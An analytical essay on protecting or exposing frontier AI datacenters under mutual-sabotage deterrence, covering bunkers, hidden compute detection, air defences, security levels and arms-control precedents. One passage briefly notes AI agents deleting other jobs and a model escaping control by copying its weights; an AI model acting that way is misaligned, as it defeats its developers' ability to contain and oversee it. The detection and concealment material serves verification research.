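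Datacenters can be built in old mines. DataSpan's *The pros and cons of underground data centers*, a vendor's guide, says that building in an existing space can be faster and cheaper because the outer shell is already there. Norway's Lefdal datacenter opened in a disused mine in 2017 and uses cold fjord water for cooling. Its owners planned for only about 200 MW, a sixth of what Colossus 2 draws, and most existing bunkers are much smaller. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes them as an expensive niche, but one that has attracted new interest since the drone strikes in the Gulf.

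Hendrycks and colleagues say that datacenters are harder to expand underground. According to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*, expansion is often not feasible unless the builders planned for it from the start. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would draw 12 times as much after three years as today's does, and a newly opened one-gigawatt bunker would no longer be near the frontier. Its owner could install newer chips, but the owners of other datacenters could do the same.

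### Where the heat goes

A datacenter turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and rock cannot carry heat away fast enough. If it spread evenly, one day's heat from a one-gigawatt site would warm 2 million cubic metres of rock, a cube 125 metres on each side, by 20°C, and each further day's heat would need another cube of the same size. Cold water stores more heat per cubic metre, but even if it could warm by 40°C, the site would use up about 200 Olympic swimming pools of it a day.

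The heat from a buried datacenter has to come out at the surface. The cooling towers on one Google building in Omaha can remove about 210 MW of heat by circulating 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Removing a gigawatt at the same rate would mean circulating 43 cubic metres a second, two-thirds of the average flow of the Thames in London. Most of this water recirculates, but towers that shed all the heat by evaporation would still use up about 36,000 cubic metres a day.

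The cooling towers have to stand in the open air, and unless the site has its own underground power plant, its electricity arrives through lines and transformers on the surface. An attacker can shut down the site by destroying this equipment without touching the chips. If replacing the cooling equipment takes eight months and replacing the chips takes four, the site is down for eight months whether or not the chips survive. Burying the chips would save the owner billions of dollars, and crews could move them to another site, but the damaged site would not restart any sooner.

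Even a deeply buried datacenter is vulnerable at its openings. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 12 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, which lies under a mountain, and aimed them at two ventilation shafts. A large datacenter produces far more heat than a centrifuge hall, so it would need bigger openings. China has no known way to deliver such a bomb to the American interior, so burial would protect American chips better than Chinese ones. Burial also helps against some nuclear attacks. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* quotes a physicist who thinks a bunker 200 feet down, with nine-foot concrete walls, would probably survive a warhead that landed more than about 1,000 feet away.

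### What gives a hidden site away

The cooling equipment that makes datacenters hard to bury also makes them hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, compares how sites of different sizes look from outside.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How well it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Badly, since few buildings this small have them |
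| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Well, since hospitals and hotels have the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Very well, since it all fits into a 12-metre container |

According to the study, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW. This claim is based on a single test, in which an image classifier found every datacenter above that size and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image that shows activity at a large bitcoin-mining datacenter in Texas.

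Electricity use can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers an undeclared training run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as Grok 4. Over two years, this would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. To keep the extra load from standing out, the site would have to share a meter with a host that normally uses at least five times as much power. Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use that much, mostly refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and the like, so inspectors could visit them all.

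The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a run takes longer than *T*, a later run with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall assumes an international agreement that slows AI research, so the rates add up to 0.49 a year and *T* is about two years. Faster progress would shorten both the useful life of a hidden run and the time inspectors have to find it.

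A project could split into hundreds of tiny sites instead, but utilities have found loads that small. In British Columbia, thousands of hidden cannabis farms were stealing electricity in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

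These methods work for a government looking for hidden sites in its own country, or for inspectors it lets in. A foreign intelligence service has to steal the grid data first, and a state that wants to hide a site can avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply up to a few hundred megawatts. About 130 MW would be enough to power 100,000 H100s.

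Observers may see underground construction without knowing what it is for. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that a military complex near Beijing might conceal an AI datacenter, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of one. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from buried cooling equipment, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

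A state can also hide chips inside a known datacenter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking such buildings for hidden rooms. Hidden chips drawing 10 MW would add only 1% to the heat from a one-gigawatt campus, far less than the usual error in estimates from satellite images.

### How large a hidden project could be

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though it considers sites near the upper end difficult to hide. It estimates that the largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million H100-equivalents, based on the number of chips that researchers cannot trace to an owner.

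Chip purchases are a poor guide to hidden datacenters in China because many chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power China had. A single site with 660,000 H100s would draw about a gigawatt, so the smuggled chips are almost certainly spread over many places. But a government that controlled a sixth of them could fill the largest site that could be hidden.

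A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than two years to complete a training run of the size that recent trends suggest for leading projects in late 2026. It would fall behind if others were racing in the open. If sabotage or a treaty had stopped the open projects, however, it could gradually take the lead, so successful deterrence would make hiding more attractive.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a situation. In its scenario, which it presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One version includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The project advances slowly because it has so little computing power, and its prospects depend mostly on how many new methods leak to it from legitimate research.

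People are harder to hide than chips. A small site needs few technicians, but a serious project needs leading researchers, whose colleagues notice when they stop publishing or change jobs. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project from scientists who worked on it. The United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's Fordow plant in 2009, more than two years before it started enriching uranium. These cases may make secret sites seem easier to detect than they are, since nobody can count the sites that were never discovered.

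Datacenters could also be hidden under the sea. China already has an underwater AI computing centre off Hainan, which The Washington Times (2025) reported was supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies maintenance as the main obstacle to secret training there. A run on 20,000 chips would stop every two or three hours at the rate of interruptions Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3. Software can work around many faults, but somebody eventually has to replace broken parts. Few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so a rival would be most likely to notice the project during installation.

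Putting datacenters in orbit would not hide them, because every space power tracks satellites. Google announced plans in 2025 to launch two test satellites with AI chips by early 2027, but its aim is to use sunlight for power rather than to hide the chips.

### What air defences can stop

Ukraine showed in October 2026 how hard datacenters are to defend. Its drones disabled three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, although Russia has some of the world's densest air defences and had been fighting off drones for years. The strikes also hit Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American chips Russia will struggle to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes datacenters' vulnerability to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems.

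Even a good defence has trouble with large attacks. If it stops each weapon with probability *q*, and the attacker sends *n* of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$P = 1 - q^n$$

Israel says its defences stopped about 99% of Iranian drones and 86% of ballistic missiles in June 2025. The table uses these rates and one for a much weaker defence.

| Weapons sent | *q* = 0.99 | *q* = 0.86 | *q* = 0.5 |
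|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.63 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

One drone would rarely disable a whole campus, so a 99% defence would protect it well against an attack of the size seen in the Gulf. But few countries have defences like Israel's, and even Israel had help from its allies. Attacking is also cheaper than defending, since a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. Guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones narrow the gap. Cruise missiles are faster than drones and carry bigger warheads. Fighter aircraft and ground batteries can shoot them down if radar detects them early enough, which is difficult because they fly low.

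Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and maneuver in flight, which makes their path hard to predict. Ukraine has used Patriots to shoot down Kinzhals, which Russia calls hypersonic. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore overstates the difficulty of stopping a single missile aimed at a site with an air-defense battery beside it, but it is right that no country could count on stopping a salvo. China's best-known hypersonic missile, the DF-17, has a range of only about 2,000 km, so it can reach datacenters in Taiwan and Japan but not in Tennessee.

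The United States has 44 interceptors it could use against Chinese intercontinental missiles. It built them to stop a small North Korean attack, and they have hit their targets in just over half of tests. If it fired four at each incoming missile, 11 missiles would use them all. Intercontinental missiles are the hardest weapons to intercept over America, but China would also be most reluctant to use them, because launching them could start a nuclear war. Small drones launched by agents nearby would be easier to stop, though they would leave little time to react.

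Plans to protect datacenters have changed since the Gulf attacks, but so far the evidence shows more rethinking than new defences. The UAE's Stargate campus, planned to cover ten square miles, is reportedly under review. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) argue that giant campuses will become high-value targets and that new datacenter hubs could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. Cheaper protection is available in the meantime. Ukraine has put sandbags and concrete around many of its power transformers, which stops fragments and some drones. An AI company could do the same for its transformers and chillers, and store spares elsewhere.

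### Retaliation in place of walls

A state can also protect a datacenter by threatening to punish anyone who attacks it. Unlike a bunker, this threat requires no construction and covers every site at once. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, while hardening its AI projects and concealing their progress. The MAIM defender who replied beneath their article calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising.

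Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p*, stopping the project is worth *B* to the attacker, and retaliation would cost it *R*. On average, the attack pays only if the chance of retaliation is below

$$r^* = \frac{pB}{R}$$

With *p* = 0.6, *B* = 50 and *R* = 200, a 15% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker dreads the project as much as the retaliation, so that *B* is also 200, the chance has to be at least 60%. The threat of retaliation is therefore least effective against a rival that expects to be subjugated, which is the kind of rival MAIM is concerned with.

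Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, so the threat of it does little against covert sabotage. And the threat may not be believable, since Beijing might doubt that an American president would risk cities over a datacenter. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, yet Ukraine hit the Yandex sites, partly in revenge for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters. The two countries had already been at war for years, so the case is weaker evidence about peacetime, when an attacker would also risk starting a war.

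### How a rival would read the construction

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of hardening datacenters could make a rival fear a bid for dominance, and they want states to agree not to harden them. The MAIM defender adds that a state could threaten to attack a large underground datacenter while a rival was still building it. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* goes further and treats a refusal to reveal a site's purpose as sufficient justification for sabotaging it. It compares this with nuclear enrichment, where states that refuse inspections face pressure and sometimes attack.

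There is some precedent for this threat. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 before either began operating. Shortly after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit an unfinished datacenter of the Russian bank Sberbank. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, and Ukraine was already at war. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but took no military action. It also waited almost 16 years after revealing Fordow before bombing it. If a government takes that long to decide, the bunker may already be finished.

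Covert interference during construction is more likely than an air strike. Soviet workers helped build the United States embassy in Moscow, and in the 1980s the United States found so many listening devices in the unfinished building that it stopped construction for years and later replaced the top floors. A bunker would take thousands of workers and several years to build, which would give a foreign intelligence service plenty of time to plant devices or recruit someone. The builders could reduce this risk by using vetted workers and domestic parts, but that would delay the opening even further.

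Others think leaving the sites exposed would be reckless. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue for protecting American AI projects against sabotage as well as espionage. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they expect China to delay shipments of the parts needed to repair a damaged site, since Chinese factories make most of the generators and transformers. Stockpiling spare parts would be sensible even without a race to superintelligence.

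Most owners also have ordinary reasons to protect their datacenters. Banks and hospitals run on the same cloud services, and Britain now classes datacenters as critical national infrastructure, as TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* notes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* discusses fortress-like datacenters as a way to keep spies from stealing the most advanced models. The attackers in the Gulf and in Russia were not trying to prevent superintelligence, so if a company builds a wall against drones after those attacks, that is little evidence that it seeks world domination.

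The kind of protection a datacenter has matters more than whether it has any. Drone defences, spare transformers and backup sites help against terrorists, storms and small wars, but would not stop a great power for long. Putting a gigawatt datacenter in a bunker makes economic sense only if its owner expects an attack by a great power and thinks the work inside is worth the extra tens of billions of dollars. A rival would have good reason to ask what that work is. The owner could answer by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn where the shafts and cooling towers are.

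## How much security deterrence can tolerate

Bunkers and air defences protect AI projects mainly against missiles, which are a last resort under MAIM. Whether milder attacks succeed depends on how well a project protects its computers and staff. MAIM's supporters want rivals to be able to get in, but not terrorists, who could steal a powerful model. Barnett and Scher, both researchers at MIRI, say security has to fall within a range, strong enough to keep models from non-state actors and weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage each other's projects. They leave open whether the main AI projects' security will fall within that range.

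### Where the range begins and ends

RAND's security levels describe the attackers a company should be able to stop, so they give rough limits for the range.

| Level | Who could probably still steal the weights | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and states | Below the range |
| SL3 | Leading states, and a few non-state groups with similar resources | Lower end |
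| SL4 | The most capable states, if they give the operation top priority | Upper end |
| SL5 | Nobody, if it works as intended | Above the range |

The leading American companies are at about SL3, which is near the lower end of the range, though nobody chose that level for deterrence. SL4 seems better in theory because it would stop most spies but not a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power.

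However, delaying a project for long probably takes several successful acts of sabotage, while a single lasting intrusion can let a state watch it for years. If a state makes four independent attempts to get in, each with a 30% chance of success, it has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8% chance of succeeding at least three times. If each attempt had an 80% chance, the chance of at least three successes would be 82%. Security could therefore improve enough to prevent serious sabotage but not enough to prevent spying. A rival would then know about the danger but could stop it only with missiles.

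These limits are approximate, because RAND's scale covers only theft, and sabotage may be easier at the same level.

### Terrorist-proof before superpower-proof

Hendrycks argues for making AI projects terrorist-proof before trying to make them superpower-proof. This order fits *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on deterrence to restrain great powers and on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi points out that deterrence depends on nonproliferation, because great powers have little reason to hold back unless only a few actors are at the frontier and the worst of the others stay well behind it. On this view, MAIM requires terrorist-proof security, but superpower-proof security would undermine it.

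The political scientist James Fearon makes another case for this order, one that does not rely on MAIM. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, somebody among eight billion people would try. States have more reason to hold back, because they fear retaliation, can agree on arms control, and would have trouble protecting their own people from the disease. Fearon is therefore somewhat less worried about states using AI to make such weapons than about individuals and small groups.

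The burden on developers supports the same conclusion. Terrorist-proof security mostly requires applying known measures thoroughly, while Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protection against states would make a developer much less competitive.

People who want SL5 can accept most of this, since a company has to pass through SL3 and SL4 to get there. They disagree with Hendrycks about what should happen once a company can keep terrorists out. He would leave the remaining weaknesses open to other great powers, at least for a time, while supporters of SL5 would continue fixing them.

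### Whether a weakness can be open only to great powers

Anyone who finds a software flaw can use it. The American National Security Agency had a tool called EternalBlue for breaking into Windows computers, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within a month, the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, had used it to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix before the tool became public, but many organisations had not installed it. An AI company would patch faster than a hospital, but it cannot fix a flaw it has deliberately left open for China.

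Hacking skill is spreading as well as tools. If the models that Chinese companies publish stay about seven months behind the American ones, then within a year or so anyone will be able to run a model as good at hacking as today's best. SL3 would then stop fewer criminals, and a company would have to move towards SL4 to stay terrorist-proof.

A company cannot judge a weakness only by the group most likely to exploit it, because small chances add up across groups. Anthropic does not claim to stop about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to those of states. If each independently had a 5% chance per year of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 40% in one year and 79% over three. The 5% is invented to illustrate the point.

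The distinction between states and other attackers is also unclear. According to the FBI, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Few people who want China to be able to inspect American AI would want North Korea to have the same access, but North Korean hackers are good enough to exploit many of the same weaknesses. Barnett and Scher ask how a country could expose its AI to sabotage by "the right actors", and nobody has a convincing answer.

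Insiders cause a similar problem. Chinese intelligence may need an employee's help to sabotage a company, so the company makes sabotage harder if it vets staff strictly and requires two people to approve every sensitive action. But without these measures, an employee could sell the weights to a criminal group or publish them out of anger. The company can't stop that employee without also stopping one who would help China.

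The AI systems themselves may be the hardest case. A model that works as a researcher has legitimate access to code and computing clusters, as the Anthropic agents that deleted other jobs did. If its developers lost control of it, it might copy its weights to computers elsewhere. The main protections against this are isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and close monitoring, all of which also hinder foreign spies. Once models can hack better than the best state teams, security strong enough to contain them will probably shut out those teams too. The acceptable range of security could therefore disappear during an intelligence recursion, when MAIM depends on it.

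### How the range might survive

Defenders of the range can reply that great powers have methods that smaller groups cannot copy. RAND judges that eight of its 38 ways to steal weights are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. These eight rely more on money, patience and legal powers than on clever code, so they spread less easily than EternalBlue did. A company could block the other 30 and still be vulnerable to a superpower. But some of these state-only methods are slow. A spy agency that tampers with equipment at the factory may have to wait years for it to reach the right datacenter, which is too long if a recursion takes months.

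A developer could also protect the weights well but leave the datacenter's transformers and chillers exposed. Terrorists mostly want the model, while a rival state wants to be able to stop the project. Damaging a transformer would cause an outage without giving the attacker the model. For people who prefer MAIM, Delaney suggests building datacenters in remote places, away from important civilian and military sites, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to lead to war.

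This separation solves much of the problem of theft, but it also prevents a rival from seeing what the AI is doing or quietly interfering with its training. The rival would lose the milder options that are supposed to come before violence, and it would need another source of information, such as inspectors.

Finally, the range only has to last as long as MAIM, which is meant to be temporary. The range probably exists today, because companies can keep out most criminals but not a determined great power. But it is narrow, and will probably narrow further as hacking skills spread and companies respond with better security.

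### What happens above the range

If security were above this range, a government could threaten sabotage only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives an example of why that would be unstable. A government sees a rival become more secretive and wrongly concludes that the rival is training its most advanced system at a certain datacenter. If the government can't check by spying or interfere covertly, it must either do nothing or fire missiles at a nuclear power based on a guess.

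Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that partial protection might be enough to cause this. Security could stop some adversaries but not others. If an American project reached SL4, China might still get in while Russia could not, and Russia would have few options other than force. Or hackers might still get in but be unable to do enough damage.

The second problem may already exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a RAND paper, observes that states have almost always used cyberattacks for limited, tactical purposes. Attackers have found it hard to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts for large ones, so cyberattacks have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists expected. Judging by this record, AI projects could be weak enough for rivals to steal from but already too resilient to sabotage for long.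 AI agents might change that by supplying the missing expertise, but they could also help defenders.

thezvi expects sabotage to become harder even if nobody sets out to end mutual vulnerability. He thinks people will have fewer chances to sabotage the work as AI systems do more of it and check it for errors, and that cyberattacks will become more difficult once companies accept the real costs of active defence. If he is right, companies could become too secure for deterrence to work simply by trying to make their training runs reliable. He is also unsure what a few months of delay would achieve.

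A threat to use missiles is less believable as the first step than as the last of several. This weakens the argument a defender of MAIM can make that missiles would still deter.

### The argument over SL5

Delaney's advice depends on whether people prefer MAIM or an American race. Those who prefer MAIM should not pursue SL5, Delaney argues, because weaker security lets other countries see into AI projects and makes cyberattacks more effective, which makes missile strikes less likely. They should also make China more aware of the risks of superintelligence and prepare plans for stopping a rival's project, so that leaders who suddenly decide to act have better options. Delaney advises those who prefer a race to harden datacenters, invest in distributed training and threaten severe retaliation. They should also reassure China with credible commitments that the United States does not plan to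 crush it.

Which advice is better depends on how one values the possible outcomes. Delaney compares a joint slowdown, after which the United States and China share the future, with a race that the United States wins. In both cases, the AI has to be safe. If a slowdown raises the chance of making it safe from 50% to 80%, and a shared future is worth 70% as much as an American-led one, the slowdown is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the race. This advantage would disappear if MAIM also brought an 11% chance of a nuclear war that destroyed all this value, and the race brought none. These numbers are invented, and a race could cause a war too. But they illustrate how two people who agree about computer security could disagree about SL5, because one worries more about losing control of AI and the other about war or Chinese power.

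The first argument for full security is that it protects a developer's lead. A developer that spends billions on a better model gains little if a rival can copy it within days, and it has less reason to slow down for safety if theft could end its lead at any moment. Full security also does the most to keep models from terrorists, because it doesn't rely on guessing which attackers will find a weakness. Rivals also have less reason to attack if they cannot succeed.

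Mazarr's version of this case draws on the history of nuclear deterrence. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM reverses this logic by basing stability on a constant threat of first strikes. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States also protect its projects well enough that nobody could gain from breaking the promise.

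Protecting nuclear missiles in submarines preserves a state's ability to retaliate, so a rival that does not attack is as safe as before. The analogy is imperfect because protecting an AI project lets its owner finish something that might eventually overcome the rival's nuclear forces. Whether SL5 is reassuring or threatening therefore depends on whether AI could overcome those forces.

Fearon thinks AI could not enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival. A state can randomise the movements of its missile launchers, use decoys, and keep its control systems off any network. Even if AI produced a near-perfect missile defence, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's ports. Since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, no leader could be confident that it would work. If Fearon is right, China could lose the AI race and still be safe from conquest, so it would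 have no need to stop a well-protected American project. RAND's Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns that deterrence depends on what leaders believe. A Chinese government that expected American AI to disarm it would have the same reason to attack even if it was wrong.

Mueller also argues that making attacks likely to fail discourages them only if each attempt is expensive. A cyber operation that costs $50 million and has a 2% chance of delaying a rival's project is still worth trying if the delay is worth more than $2.5 billion. SL5 might therefore reduce the damage from hacking without reducing the number of attempts. Companies would also have to pay for most of the protection in advance, and a weak point they overlooked could waste much of that money.

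Security does not threaten a rival the way new missiles do. Mueller notes that most measures for protecting AI provide little offensive power, and he considers the ability to identify attackers desirable in every case. But he says that a state cannot have maximum protection and maximum vulnerability at once. A well-protected state that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to do so by some means other than staying vulnerable.

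China may not want to stop American AI. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the United States pay for the pioneering work, then steal the results and rely on China to put them to better use. SL5 would remove this relatively peaceful option. The effect of full security is therefore hard to predict, because China could conclude either that sabotage is pointless or that it is too dangerous to keep waiting.

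### Why a rival might attack before defences improve

Even if everyone would be safer at SL5, getting there could be dangerous. A state that can sabotage a project today but expects to lose that ability next year has a reason to do it now. A simple model shows when that reason is strong enough for the state to act.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival will eventually make its bid for dominance, *V* the value of stopping the bid, and *C* the cost of an attack. An attack succeeds with probability *p*<sub>now</sub> today or *p*<sub>later</sub> once security has improved. A state that attacks now pays *C* in any case, but gains *V* only if the attack succeeds and there would have been a bid. A state that waits pays *C* only if the bid happens. The average results are

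$$\text{attack now} = q\,p_{\text{now}}V - C \qquad\qquad \text{wait} = q\,(p_{\text{later}}V - C)$$

Attacking now is therefore better than waiting when

$$q\,(p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{later}})\,V > (1-q)\,C$$

The left side is the benefit of attacking while the odds are better. The right side is the average loss from attacking a rival that was never going to make a bid.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *q* be 0.5, *V* ten times *C*, and *p*<sub>now</sub> 0.8. If better security would cut the chance of success to 0.3, the left side is 2.5*C* and the right side is 0.5*C*, so the state should attack now. If the chance would fall only to 0.75, the left side is 0.25*C*, and the state should wait. The break-even point is a later chance of 0.7. The table gives this point for other values, keeping *p*<sub>now</sub> at 0.8. A state does better to attack now if it expects its later chance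 of success to be below the number shown.

| Chance of a bid (*q*) | *V* = 5*C* | *V* = 10*C* | *V* = 50*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Never | Never | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Whether a rival should attack depends heavily on how strongly it suspects a bid. Suppose *V* is ten times *C* and a planned upgrade would reduce the chance of success to 0.6. A rival that sees a 25% chance of a bid should wait, but if the upgrade convinces it that the chance is 50%, it should attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, advises the United States to choose its public statements carefully so that it shows resolve without exposing its vulnerability. A government that announces a date for SL5 exposes its vulnerability by telling rivals how long its projects will remain open to attack.

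The attacker's expected losses from attacking (*C*) matter just as much. A missile strike could start a nuclear war, so *C* is enormous and waiting usually looks better. For covert sabotage, *C* may be very small compared with what is at stake (*V*). If *V* is 100 times *C*, a state that sees only a 10% chance of a bid should attack now if it expects its chance of success to drop from 0.8 to below 0.71 by waiting. Plans for better network security are therefore more likely to prompt early sabotage than an early air strike. But a saboteur would also risk losing its ability to observe the project, and a small attack might not delay the bid long enough to be worth much.

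The model assumes that a state that waits will notice the bid in time, but security makes the state less likely to notice. In the earlier case where the later chance of success is 0.75, waiting is worth 3.25*C* and attacking now 3*C*, so waiting is slightly better. But if the state has only an 80% chance of noticing the bid, waiting is worth 2.6*C*, and it should attack now. A security upgrade that mainly makes a bid harder for a rival to notice can therefore provoke an attack, even if it hardly affects the rival's ability to do damage.

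The model also treats success as final, whereas most sabotage only delays a project. It assumes one attack with a fixed downside for the attacker, although the downside of attacking datacenters might be smaller if the two countries were already at war. It leaves out the possibility that an attack could make the victim more determined to race, or cause it to improve its security sooner. It also doesn't account for the fact that the attacker may not know any of the probabilities, or that if both countries can attack, each has to consider that the other may be about to do so. Most importantly, it assumes that leaders follow the average result, whereas Mueller observes that they tend to avoid war when they know the risks are large.

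thezvi notes that states have rarely attacked to stop a rival's weapons programme, even when it would have made strategic sense. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND consider a preventive war over advanced AI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, better security for the country that is behind might matter more for peace than better security for the leader, because a leader that could easily wreck its rival's projects might be tempted to do so before the rival caught up.

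The table also suggests when a country should improve its security. If *V* is ten times *C*, a rival that sees only a 10% chance of a bid has no reason to attack early, however good the defences will become. The same improvement in security is much more dangerous once the rival thinks a bid is likely. A country that wants SL5 should therefore reach it well before its companies are close to a recursion, and preferably for ordinary reasons such as preventing theft. But if AI systems automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5, as now seems likely, the most important improvements in security will come when rivals are most alarmed.

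## Keeping AI projects vulnerable by agreement

States could avoid this dangerous period by agreeing to leave their AI projects exposed. The projects are exposed now by accident, because security is weak and there are few frontier datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep them exposed deliberately. The MAIM defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article wants states to keep their computing power concentrated and unhardened, and also to disclose where it is and what it is doing. The precedent is a Cold War treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their defences against each other's nuclear missiles.

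### What the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile base in North Dakota. It shut the site down within months of activating it in 1975 because the site cost too much for the little protection it gave, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

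The American and Soviet governments reasoned that defences would make nuclear war more likely. A country that could stop most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. In 1983 Ronald Reagan instead proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, which he offered to share so that neither country would have to fear a first strike. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The AI equivalent of a shared shield would be for both sides to reach SL5.

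The treaty had mixed results. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes that both countries went on adding warheads, because the companion agreements limited the number of missiles and engineers had learned to put several warheads on each. An agreement that counted AI chips would have a similar weakness, since newer chips do more work than older ones.

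The Soviet Union also cheated. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) forbade both sides to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Even so, an American satellite did not spot an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia until July 1983, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported. The radar stood ten storeys high and had been under construction for several years. The Soviet government denied the violation until October 1989, when its foreign minister admitted it to parliament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The treaty could survive such a long dispute because one radar did not protect a country. If a forbidden training run took 100 days, it would finish long before a six-year dispute about the datacenter was settled.

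In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He wanted missile defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and argued that Washington and Moscow no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other. Russia objected but stayed in START, which limited offensive weapons.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years partly because missile defence was expensive and worked badly, so both sides lost little by giving it up. Bunkers for datacenters are also expensive and work badly, so a promise not to build them is a plausible first step. Good computer security is much harder to give up, because companies need it to protect themselves from thieves.

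### What states would promise

Each of the proposed measures would preserve a different part of what makes sabotage possible.

| Promise | What it would preserve |
|---|---|
| No datacenters in bunkers, on submarines or at secret sites | A rival's ability to find and hit the project |
| Large training runs only at declared datacenters | A small number of targets |
| Regular checks on where chips are | Warning that chips are moving to undeclared sites |
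| Inspections | Knowledge of what the chips are doing, even if spies can no longer get in |
| Datacenters far from cities | The option of an attack that kills few people |

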